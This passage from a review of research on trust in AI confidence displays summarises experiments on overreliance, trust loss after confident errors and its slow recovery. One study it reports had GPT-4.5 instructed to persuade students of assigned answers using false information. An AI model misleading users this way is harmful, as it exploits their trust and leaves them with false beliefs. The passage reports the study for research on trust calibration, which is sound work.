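Users of the overconfident AI became more careful. Their overreliance was 32%, against 41% for the uninformed users in the first experiment (p = .006), but their underreliance was higher, at 80% against 73% (p = .003). Across thirty photographs, they switched to about one fewer wrong answer and one and a half fewer right ones, and their gain in accuracy did not reliably change (p = .62). The extra caution could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one, as it might with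 a drug dose.

The example in the warning may have contributed to the underreliance because it described a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. A participant who took the example literally would read "80%" as 60%, below the 65% that people managed alone, and would sensibly keep her own answer. If she had known the real gap, she would have read it as 70% and followed the AI.

Participants with a biased display received both a warning and feedback, so it is also unclear how much each contributed to the change. The group with the matching display saw the same AI get three of ten photographs wrong, but they trusted its answers almost as much as the uninformed group had (5.0 against 5.2, p = .33) and followed it just as often. So seeing the AI make mistakes was not enough to put people off. The warning probably caused most of the change, since ten results are weak evidence of a ten-point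 bias. But a participant could also have noticed that the AI's final score of 70% was lower than most of the percentages she had just seen. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give some people only the warning and others only the feedback. It should also randomly assign people to be informed or not, because the comparison here is between two experiments with different participants.

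The underconfident AI is the most revealing case because telling people about its bias should have made them rely on it more. Its average displayed confidence of 60% is lower than a participant's own 65%, so a participant who takes it at face value should usually ignore the AI. Knowing that the figure is too low gives her a reason to follow it. But informed participants followed it only slightly more often than uninformed ones (45% against 40%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = .39). They also trusted its answers less (4.4 against 5.0, p = .004). They followed it much less often than informed participants followed the AI whose displayed confidence matched its accuracy (45% against 59%, p = .006), although both AIs were equally accurate.

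The researchers suggest that people apply social rules to computers and see a lack of confidence as a lack of skill. The experiments with human advisers don't support this very well, since they found little or no penalty for underconfidence.

A simpler explanation is that people heard that something was wrong with the AI and rated it lower overall. Participants who distrusted its confidence scores also tended to distrust its answers (a correlation of 0.65), though some people may simply give high or low ratings to everything. Participants also had to work out how to use the message, which defined "unconfident" and gave an example but did not include a correction such as "when this AI shows 60%, it is right about 70% of the time". People might use a correction like that more successfully than a label, but this experiment did not test one.

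### Assistants that are always wrong

A ten-point bias is hard to see even with feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice a much more obvious problem by having them discuss a series of questions with an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

Their study varied the assistant's accuracy, not its displayed confidence. The assistant showed no percentage, so the results do not directly measure whether people notice overconfidence. They are still relevant because users must be able to tell how often an AI is right before they can tell whether its confidence is too high.

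In each of the four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and stated how sure they were of each answer. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. They used GPT-5 in the fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then.

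The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. They covered questions on which the participant was very confident, though she was right on only two. The assistant agreed with two of her four answers and disagreed with the other two. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant. The table gives the share who then switched to its answer.

| Experiment and feedback | Participant's confidence before the last conversation | Always right so far | Half right so far | Always wrong so far |
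|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 21% on average | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 23% on average | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 95% on average | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 95% on average | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: feedback | 90% on average | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, took place at different times, so other differences between the groups might have explained the results. The third removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. About half had conversations with the assistant, while the others saw only a one-line hint. In conversations with feedback, the assistant's record made a large difference to how many students it persuaded (67% against 21%, p < .001). Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded more students than the one that had always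 been right, but this difference may well be due to chance (48% against 38%, p = .35).

Anyone who sees the results can easily detect an assistant that is wrong four times in a row, because one that was really right 90% of the time would do this only once in 10,000 sets of four. Students who got no feedback didn't notice. Large errors are easier to notice than small ones only when users find out that they are errors.

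People who learn from feedback that an AI is reliable will also follow it when it is wrong. On the last question in the third experiment, the student had always been right and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The 67% who gave in to the assistant with a perfect record made a reasonable mistake, because they had just learned that two of their four confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right about all four questions.

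### Noticing an error without distrusting the assistant

Even without feedback, people could sometimes tell that a particular answer was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of students who disagreed with it when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that among people who were right, an AI persuaded 82% of those who were 50% sure of their answer, but 60% of those who were 90% sure. Among people who were wrong, their confidence made less difference (83% and 77%).

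People who knew something about the subject were better at resisting false arguments, but in the experiments without feedback, this did not make them more sceptical of the assistant on the last question. A student might reject one bad argument without becoming more suspicious of the next one, especially if nobody confirms that she was right.

Students' opinions of the assistant reflected its accuracy slightly better than their decisions did. In the second experiment, students who had never received feedback rated how often the assistant was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the assistant that had been right in the first four conversations and 4.0 for the one that had been wrong in all four (p < .01), although both persuaded about nine in ten students at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been slightly aware of the difference, but not enough to affect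 their decisions.

Students who received feedback noticed the assistant's errors but did not fully act on them. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant 5.6 for how often it was wrong, yet it still persuaded 61% of them in the last conversation. Given how unsure they were, only about 40% would have switched by chance. They also couldn't tell that the assistant had been instructed to mislead them, and thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes.

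Part of the assistant's influence came from its arguments. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer without reasons. With feedback, hints persuaded 25% of students if the assistant had always been right before and 6% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The assistant was more persuasive overall in conversation than through hints (42% against 17%, p < .001), but Jones and colleagues found no reliable sign that conversation changed how strongly the track record affected persuasion (p = .57). A long explanation may help users judge an answer, but it can also persuade them to accept one from a source they have good reason to doubt.

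The conversations did occasionally contain a clue that the assistant was wrong. It gave up its position in 8% of the conversations in which it was defending a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it was defending a true one. A user who saw it back down could therefore be almost certain that it had been wrong.

### How far the result applies to ordinary use

The study may exaggerate how little people notice without feedback. The assistant was trying to mislead them, whereas an AI in everyday use isn't normally instructed to defend false answers. The researchers also made sure that the assistant agreed with each participant on exactly half of the first four questions, and that half of the participant's own answers to those questions were wrong. This removed evidence that people normally have, since an adviser who keeps contradicting you on a subject you know well is probably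 unreliable. Jones and colleagues cite two studies of advice, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, apparently by using their own knowledge this way.

That method works only when users know enough to judge the answers. A programmer can run the code that an AI writes, and an accountant may spot a wrong tax rule. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness can neither test the answer nor judge it from experience, and may wait weeks for a clear answer from a doctor.

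The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants as persuaders. The 263 people making the decisions received feedback and were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, though 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant (p = .50). The gap between humans and AI was statistically significant (p = .002).

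This suggests that research on human advisers may underestimate how strongly people react to an AI's track record. Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past results as a better guide to its next answer. Or the human persuaders may have lost the benefit of their good records by explaining right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the truth, compared with about 5% for the AI, and their messages were a quarter as long. These differences make it impossible to tell how much people's beliefs about machines mattered.

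### Errors without a hedge

Many AI systems don't show their confidence as a percentage, so users can judge it only from the wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often language models express doubt without being asked to. They put 142 factual questions to five models with publicly available weights, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

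The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The details missing from some questions do not explain the lack of hedging, because the models hedged even less often when they got a complete question wrong (22% of wrong answers) than when they got an incomplete one wrong (27%).

Sadi and colleagues counted plain statements as unhedged, along with answers that included milder words such as "likely" or "generally", so the figure doesn't mean that the models sounded certain in three-quarters of their errors. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The models were also instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have led them to hedge less. The coding required some judgement, since the two raters agreed only moderately at first. They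 reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers.

Hedges carried some information. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and 64% of hedged answers were wrong. The absence of a hedge was much less useful, since 40% of unhedged answers were wrong, compared with about 44% of all attempted answers. The AUC was only 0.56.

A user of such a model can't do the calculation at the start of this section, because a plain sentence gives no percentage to compare with the results. If she learns that the answer was wrong, she can revise her estimate of how often the model is right. Whether the model was also overconfident depends on how much confidence she read into the sentence.

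## How far trust falls after a few exposed errors, and how slowly it returns

People who get feedback notice when an AI is wrong several times in a row, but testing whether their trust recovers requires an experiment that continues long after the errors stop. Dhuliawala and colleagues ran such an experiment with 297 people, most of whom saw an AI give sixty answers that included a short stretch of errors.

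### Sixty bets on an AI's answers

On each turn of the betting game, participants saw a question, the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, then bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right or wrong. They learned immediately whether the AI had been right and how much they had won or lost.

The researchers had ChatGPT write maths and trivia questions that sound answerable but lack a key detail, so nobody could know the answers. Each question had two plausible answers, one of which counted as right. The researchers had also tried real trivia questions, but some participants looked up the answers to earn more. With the invented questions, the displayed confidence was the only useful clue.

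The AI was a simulation. For each question, a random process first decided whether the answer was right and then drew a confidence level, with every value in the range equally likely:

| Type of answer | Chance of being right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confidently incorrect | 0% | – | 70–100% |
| Unconfidently correct | 100% | 10–40% | – |

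The confidence shown with the ordinary answers is too low on average, but it separates right answers from wrong ones very well. Every answer above 55% is right and every one below 45% is wrong. The AUC is about 0.96, well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues report for language models. A participant who accepted every ordinary answer shown at 45% or more and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of them correctly, which is the best result possible using the confidence alone.

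A control group of 39 people saw 60 ordinary answers. Another 30 people saw 10 ordinary answers, then 5 wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. A further 40 people saw the same sequence, except that the 5 wrong answers were replaced with correct ones given with low confidence.

The control group soon learned to bet more, and its judgements improved. It bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly. The group that saw five confident errors bet 5 cents on average (p < .0001) and judged 78% correctly (p = .03).

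These averages appear to cover the whole session, so part of the 11-point gap in correct judgements must come from the five bad answers. Anyone who believed the display got those wrong, and five misses in sixty lower a score by eight points. What people did during the 45 ordinary answers that followed is more interesting.

Comparisons between groups can also mislead because one group may contain more cautious gamblers. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore used interrupted time series analysis to compare people's later bets with their own earlier ones. This method models a person's bets as a starting level plus a steady trend, with each bet allowed to depend on the ones just before it. It then estimates how far the bets after the fifteenth question are above or below the earlier trend. After five confident errors, they were 1.4 cents below it (p < .05). The model allows only for a single permanent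 shift, so this estimate can't show whether the drop faded.

People also earned less long after the miscalibrated answers ended. From the sixteenth question on, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question. People who had seen five correct answers given with low confidence earned 4.2 cents, and those who had seen five wrong answers given with high confidence earned 4.0.

### One bad answer, or nine

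Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the experiment with one, three, seven and nine confident errors in a row. In this table, "drop" is the time series estimate, and the earnings start from about the nineteenth question, when the longest run of errors ended.

| Confident errors | People | Drop in bets | Bet, to question 40 | Judged correctly, to question 40 | Bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 | Earned per question |
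|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 27 | 0.5¢ (p = .24) | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 39 | 0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 30 | 1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 30 | 1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 30 | 0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error had no reliable effect on bets. Three reliably lowered them, five lowered them more, and further errors did not lower them any further. The groups are small, so the differences between five, seven and nine errors may mean little. The results for the group with three errors are also odd, since it judged answers fairly poorly throughout but earned almost as much as the control group.

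Bets barely recovered, and none of the groups that saw errors closed its gap with the control group. In the last twenty questions, people who had seen five errors were still betting 1.5 cents less than the control group, even though they had seen at least 25 ordinary answers since the errors.

Judgement recovered in the groups that had seen five or more errors. After nine errors, people judged only 72% of the next answers correctly, probably because many had learned to distrust high confidence and kept doing so when it became informative again. For comparison, someone who rejected every ordinary answer shown at 70% or more would score about 65%. By the last twenty questions, the nine-error group had risen to 84%, the seven-error group had gone from 80% to 86%, and the five-error group was at 90%, almost level with the control group. In the groups with one or three errors, judgement hardly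 changed between the two periods.

The data show lasting caution but not a collapse of reliance. If the AI is right on 70 of every 100 questions and people misjudge only 10, they can have rejected at most 10 of the 70 right answers. So by the end, people who had seen five confident errors were still accepting at least 86% of the right answers, and those who had seen nine were accepting at least 77%.

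Over the last twenty questions, people who had seen five errors earned less than the control group, nearly all because they bet less. If people bet as much on their bad judgements as on their good ones, the averages imply that the control group earned 5.7 cents per question and the five-error group 4.2 cents. Smaller bets account for about 1.3 cents of that difference, and worse judgement for only 0.2. After nine errors, the two causes matter about equally.

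The game could not have shown people abandoning the AI, because they had no other source of answers and had to give a verdict on every question, even if they staked nothing on it. Outside the laboratory, a person who is less sure of her judgement might check more answers, or go back to doing the work herself. We can't tell from a drop of 1.5 cents which she would do, or how often.

### Whether the caution was a mistake

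Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the lower bets as damage to human-AI collaboration, and the lower bets did reduce earnings. But a careful bettor had some reason to stay cautious. About 14 of 55 ordinary answers have confidence of 70% or more, and all of them are right. Adding five confident errors makes the record 14 right out of 19, or roughly three in four. The control group saw about 16 high-confidence answers, all correct. So someone who counted every question equally would still have been less sure of a high-confidence answer at the end of the session than a member of the control group.

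Staking the full 10 cents would have maximized average winnings even at a three-in-four chance of winning, but the control group didn't bet that way either. People seem to have used the stake to express how sure they felt, and if so, lower stakes were appropriate.

The display's overall calibration was about the same with the five confident errors as without them. Dhuliawala and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.29 for the control group's questions and 0.28 for the questions that included the errors. (They print these numbers as percentages, but the rule that generates the answers gives a value near 0.27, so they must be fractions.) Calibration improved at the top of the scale. In the control group, displayed confidence for high-confidence answers averaged about 78%, which was too low because those answers were always right. With the five errors included, it averaged about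 79%, and 74% of the answers were right.

Five confident errors made the displayed confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, lowering the AUC over the whole session from about 0.96 to about 0.76. People had learned within ten questions that high confidence meant a right answer, and then suddenly it didn't. The experiment is often relevant to arguments about miscalibration, but strictly it tests how people react when a reliable signal fails for a while. People might react much less strongly to a display that was steadily ten points too high but still ranked its answers correctly.

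The five errors also came in a row. An AI that was right 85% of the time, as it claimed, would get five answers in a row wrong in only about one of every 13,000 sets of five. Participants could reasonably conclude that the AI had broken, and nobody told them it had been repaired. In ordinary use, the same five errors might be spread over months and look like bad luck.

### Distrust spreads from one subject to another

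Many people use the same AI for unrelated tasks, so Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether confident errors in one subject affect trust in another. They gave participants a mix of labelled maths and trivia questions. The AI made confident errors only in maths for 31 people and only in trivia for another 31.

Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other (both p < .05). Average bets were 5.0 and 5.4 cents respectively, a small but reliable difference. So people used the labels, but more than half of the drop carried over to the subject where the AI had made no unusual errors.

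Jurors in the witness experiments also discounted testimony about an accident because the witness had been wrong about something else. This makes sense if a person's overconfidence is a general trait. It may make sense with an AI too, if a single model answers every question and the user has no evidence that its errors are limited to certain subjects. But it means that errors in a system's weakest subject can lose the developer users' trust even in the subject it handles best.

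### Predicting the next bet

Researchers can also measure the effect of past experience by how much it helps predict what someone will do next. Dhuliawala and colleagues trained several statistical models on data from most participants and tested them on the others. The models predicted whether a person would accept the AI's answer and how much she would stake.

| Information used | Predicted acceptance correctly | Average error in predicted stake |
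|---|---|---|
| None (same guess every time) | 69.2% | 3.2¢ |
| Displayed confidence only | 81.8% | 2.9¢ |
| Confidence and a summary of past bets and judgements | 82.8% | 2.0¢ |
| The sequence, read one question at a time | 85.0% | 1.8¢ |

The middle two rows come from random forest models, and the last comes from a recurrent neural network, which carries information from each question to the next.

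Displayed confidence predicts most of whether people accept an answer, and adding a summary of the person's history improves the prediction by only one percentage point. History is the better predictor of how much they bet. This fits the last twenty questions, where people who had seen confident errors accepted most of the right answers but bet less on them.

The result is weaker evidence about trust than Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest. The most useful piece of history by far was a person's average previous bet, which partly reflects temperament. Someone who always stakes 3 cents is easy to predict from her past bets, whether or not the AI's confidence has ever misled her. The recurrent network gives somewhat better evidence, because its internal state changed sharply when the miscalibrated answers arrived, and changed more for confident errors than for correct answers given with low confidence.

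### How far seven minutes can stretch

The session took 6.7 minutes on average, or about seven seconds per question, so "long-term" in this experiment means five minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people use a search engine in bursts, and that the gaps between them might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. A gap could also strengthen mistrust if a user remembers the error and forgets the forty unremarkable answers that followed.

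Because the questions were invented, participants in the betting game also couldn't use their own knowledge to judge the AI's answers. They had only the percentage and the outcome. A user who knows something about the subject can recognise a good answer, so the AI can earn back trust without help from its confidence display. Participants therefore probably reacted more strongly to a misleading percentage than people who could also judge the answers would.

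### Do people abandon an AI that errs?

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported what became known as algorithm aversion, the best-known claim about machine errors. As *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, people stop using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and they punish the algorithm more than they would a human adviser. This is a harsher reaction than any in the betting game.

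Anthis and colleagues found a much milder reaction. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then had several chances to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents for a correct diagram, and named the most they would pay for each chance. A randomly drawn price decided whether they got it, so they had a reason to bid what they thought it was worth.

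People bid an average of 27 cents for a chance to use the tool after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Both drops were small but statistically significant. If the tool continued to succeed at the rate people had just seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Its value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst records, while bids fell by only 6. People who had seen a nearly perfect record bid furthest below that value, perhaps because they had to write the prompts themselves and doubted that they could do it well.

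Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams also made no reliable difference (23 versus 25 cents, p = .16). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more because they are more surprising. The tool displayed no confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have reacted more strongly to a failure if the tool had displayed a high confidence percentage.

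Seeing outcomes can even increase reliance on an AI. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, ran two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI's estimates were usually better than theirs. After each couple, half of the participants learned what had happened.

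Feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments (p < .001 and p < .003). This is consistent with people learning from the record, which favoured the AI. The control group's rising bets in the betting game show the same pattern.

Despite this increase, participants reacted sharply to individual failures. When moving towards the AI's estimate made a participant's own estimate worse, she gave the AI's advice less weight on the next couple (p < .001). Without feedback, this effect was not significant (p = .59). Ahn and colleagues measured the reaction only on the next couple, so their results don't show how long it lasted.

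Feedback also led people to go beyond the AI's estimate more often (21% of responses, up from 8%) and to move away from it more often (7%, up from 3%). Both kinds of response hurt accuracy when they were extreme, which may be why feedback reliably improved people's final estimates in only one of the two experiments. People can rely on an AI more on average and still use it badly if they follow it too readily after it succeeds and go against it after it fails.

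### When need overrides distrust

Jones and colleagues' experiments with an AI assistant show that people can come to rely on it again even though it has done nothing to earn that. In the first experiment, where students got feedback, the share of disagreeing students who were persuaded by the always-wrong assistant fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The share fell from 77% to 54% for the assistant that was right half the time, and rose from 80% to 95% for the one that was always right.

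On the fifth question, the always-wrong assistant's success in getting students to follow it went back up to 61%. Students had been very sure of their answers to the first four questions (91% on average) but were unsure of this one (21%). They rated this assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still followed it when they had little idea of the answer themselves.

Recovery is hard to measure because a user who relies on the AI more after an error may have regained trust, or may have reached a question she can't answer alone. The betting game avoided this problem because every question was equally impossible. A company that looked only at how often people accept its AI's suggestions could mistake a need for help for regained trust.

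### Long runs of bad and good answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people an AI's answer to each of forty questions, with an explanation, and asked them each time to rate their trust in it from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong, with explanations written to make them sound plausible, and ten were right. The paper describes no feedback to participants about which answers were right.

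Average trust slipped from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Trust in each answer did not depend on whether the previous one had been right. General trust in AI also hardly changed, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Most people gave the same rating before and after the experiment, and about as many moved from "neutral" to "somewhat trust" (10.9%) as moved the other way (10.1%).

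Fan and colleagues also report that after a person had detected one misleading explanation, trust in the next answer averaged 4.1. After ten in a row, it was close to 2, and after ten good experiences in a row, it was above 5.8. They conclude that repeatedly detecting misleading explanations lowers trust and that a run of sound explanations restores it.

The comparison doesn't support this conclusion. Fan and colleagues counted an attack as detected whenever someone rated their trust at 3 or less. A person who has just given ten low ratings in a row probably tends to give low ratings, so her eleventh will probably be low too. The same goes for people who rate everything highly. The streaks may therefore separate sceptical people from trusting ones without showing that either group changed. To show a change, an experimenter would have to assign the streaks at random and tell people the outcomes,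 as Dhuliawala and colleagues did with their run of confident errors.

### Early errors and late ones

In the betting game, the confident errors always began at the eleventh question, after people had learned to rely on the display. Trust might fall further if the errors came at the very start, because people would not yet have seen the AI do well, or at the end, because the errors would still be fresh in their minds.

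*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier robot studies that differ on when errors damage trust most. In one study, people trusted a robot less if it failed at the end of a task than if it failed early or midway. In another, severe errors at the start reduced trust more than errors at the end.

Freel and colleagues put 364 people in the role of a military operator or a social media moderator. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. For some, the AI made no mistakes. For the rest, it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point, and the mistake was either serious or minor. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image. The researchers conclude that both timing and severity affect trust, and they warn that a company could make an AI look more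 reliable by arranging for its outputs to "end on a high note".

A single rating at the end can't distinguish a lasting loss of trust from a temporary one. People who saw the error last rated the AI moments later, while those who saw it first watched thirteen correct classifications before rating it. If the people who saw the error last had seen thirteen more images before giving their rating, the difference might have disappeared.

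The timing of errors may also matter less when people can decide how to use the advice. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a laboratory study, found that participants with more control over how they used an algorithm's predictions did not react differently to early and late errors.

### Winning trust back

An AI that has made confident errors could try to regain trust by apologising, explaining what went wrong, promising to do better, or performing better. Most experiments on this have used robots that failed at a task without displaying misleading confidence.

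In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failure, below where it had started. After an information-gathering task, the same people's trust was 74.2 when the robot succeeded and 54.1 when it failed. An apology restored part of the lost trust, and improved people's view of the robot's communication more than their view of its competence. The study recommends that robots also offer a confidence score and evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace. The photograph would help after a confident error, but another confidence score would not help much if the last one caused the distrust.

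Verbal attempts to repair trust lose their effect when a robot keeps failing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments in which Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations after several failures. None of them fully restored trust. The most effective explanations blamed something outside the robot's control. Similarly, the twin in Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiment restored most of a mistaken witness's credibility by making his error understandable.

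Improved performance seems to restore trust better than words do. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which a robot showed that it had improved after an update, and people came to trust it more than they had at first.

In the betting game, bets didn't recover even after the AI followed its confident errors with 45 good answers, but participants there had no reason to think that anything had changed. The AI had been reliable before, then failed without warning, and might do so again. A visible update gives people a reason to discount the old errors, which a run of good answers alone does not.

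Dhuliawala and colleagues could test why bets stay low by telling half of the participants, after the fifth error, that the AI's confidence display had been faulty and that a new version had replaced it. If those participants went back to betting 6.8 cents and the others stayed at 5.3, the others would be betting less mainly because they feared more errors. If both groups stayed low, a grudge against the AI or a general wariness of betting would seem more likely.

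A developer who announces such a fix has to be right about it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a framework for handling robot failures, describes research showing that people's trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair.

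## Whether overconfidence costs more than underconfidence

The betting game suggests that people forgive an AI more easily for showing too little confidence than for showing too much. If so, developers who can't get the display right should err on the low side, but that advice depends on three claims: that overconfidence lowers trust more, that it leads to worse decisions, and that it deserves a heavier penalty because its errors do more harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a user might forgive an underconfident AI and still lose a lot by ignoring it.

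### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues report that five right answers shown with low confidence affected people's bets much less than five wrong answers shown with high confidence. They compared each group's bets with the control group's but don't report a direct test between the two groups. Later earnings fell by almost the same amount in both groups.

The two groups also saw AIs of different accuracy, because all five confident answers were wrong and all five hesitant ones were right. After fifteen questions, the AI had been right about 47% of the time for the group that saw the confident answers and 80% for the group that saw the hesitant ones. People may have bet less because the AI had started to fail, whatever confidence it showed. Failures didn't have to lower bets, since participants could bet just as much on an answer being wrong, but five in a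 row may make someone less sure of everything about the system.

The confident errors were also further from the truth. Counting a wrong answer as 0 and a right one as 1, and averaging over each range of displayed confidence m, gives expected squared errors of

$$\frac{1}{0.3}\int_{0.7}^{1.0} m^2\,dm = 0.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{0.3}\int_{0.1}^{0.4} (1-m)^2\,dm = 0.57$$

By this measure, the group that saw overconfidence got a dose about 28% larger.

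A fairer experiment would give four groups the same session except for five answers in the middle. Those five would be all correct or all wrong, with confidence of either 70–100% or 0–30%. The effect of overconfidence would be the difference in later bets between the two groups that saw wrong answers, and the effect of underconfidence would be the difference between the two groups that saw correct answers. Accuracy would then be the same within each comparison, and overconfidence and underconfidence would have the same average squared error of 0.73.

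Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiments had these four groups, but used human advisers and ratings instead of bets. In the first study, overconfidence lowered an adviser's credibility rating by 0.61 points and underconfidence lowered it by 0.33. In the second, where feedback was free, the drops were 0.59 and 0.14. The difference between the two drops is twice the overall difference between unconfident and confident advisers, so the test for an overall effect of confidence also tests whether the drops differ. That test gave p = .19 in the first study and p = .10 in the second. Both results point towards a larger drop for overconfidence, but neither is reliable alone, and the overconfident adviser was also further off.

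Li and Steyvers held the AI's accuracy at 50% and shifted its confidence up or down by the same amount in log odds. Over the first ten trials, people correctly judged 55% of the overconfident AI's answers and 62% of the underconfident AI's, but by the last ten the gap had disappeared (87% and 88%). This is a clean comparison of how well people read the two displays, but it doesn't show which AI they trusted more, because the experiment didn't ask participants to rate their trust or let them choose their stakes.

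### People who rate themselves too high or too low

Dhuliawala and colleagues cite an economics experiment as a parallel to their result, but warn that findings about people may not carry over to AI. The experiment, reported in Thoma's *Is Underconfidence Favored over Overconfidence?* (2013), had 216 participants, mostly students in Munich. Everyone spent five minutes on visual reasoning puzzles, and two-thirds then guessed their rank, from 1 to 8. The rest each judged a pair of people with the same true rank, knowing only how far each person's guess was too high or too low. Because the two people had ranked equally, this design avoids the accuracy problem in the betting game.

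Some judges chose which of the two should receive 5 euros. Others bet on which would win a second round of puzzles. Each judge made choices for a range of possible guesses:

| Choice | Judges giving a reward (40) | Judges betting on the winner (32) |
|---|---|---|
| One rank too high, or one too low | 65% chose the underconfident person | 63% |
| Two ranks too high, or two too low | 88% chose the underconfident person | 75% |
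| One rank too high, or exactly right | 10% chose the overconfident person | 28% |
| One rank too low, or exactly right | 5% chose the underconfident person | 53% |
| Two ranks too high, or exactly right | 3% chose the overconfident person | 16% |
| Two ranks too low, or exactly right | 8% chose the underconfident person | 41% |

Judges clearly preferred underconfidence for errors of two ranks (p < .001 for rewards and p = .004 for bets), but the evidence is weak for errors of one rank. Thoma's one-sided tests for those errors give p = .040 and p = .108, and two-sided tests would roughly double both values.

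When judges could reward someone who had guessed correctly, they rejected the underconfident person about as firmly as the overconfident one. But they penalised overconfidence more when they had to choose between the two. In the bets, underconfidence hardly counted against a person, as about half the judges backed someone who had guessed one rank too low over someone who had guessed correctly.

Judges said that they liked modest people and that someone with a low opinion of himself would try harder next time. The published version, *Under- versus overconfidence* (2016), also emphasises likeability and the expectation of winning. However, the underconfident person was no more likely to win the second round.

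These reasons apply poorly to AI. A user may find a hesitant chatbot more pleasant, but she has little reason to think its doubt will make it work harder on the next question. If people forgive underconfidence mainly because they read it as modesty and ambition, they may forgive it less in an AI. The task also differed, because Thoma's judges learned the exact size of each error and compared two people directly, whereas an AI user usually has to infer one system's bias from a series of answers.

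### Logic puzzles with an AI that is right half the time

Miscalibration that barely affects trust can still make people's decisions much worse. In the city-photograph experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), for example, people lost about as much accuracy by underusing an underconfident AI as by following an overconfident one too readily.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested 184 people on twenty hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. Each suggestion came with a phrase describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on half the puzzles, whereas people working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right.

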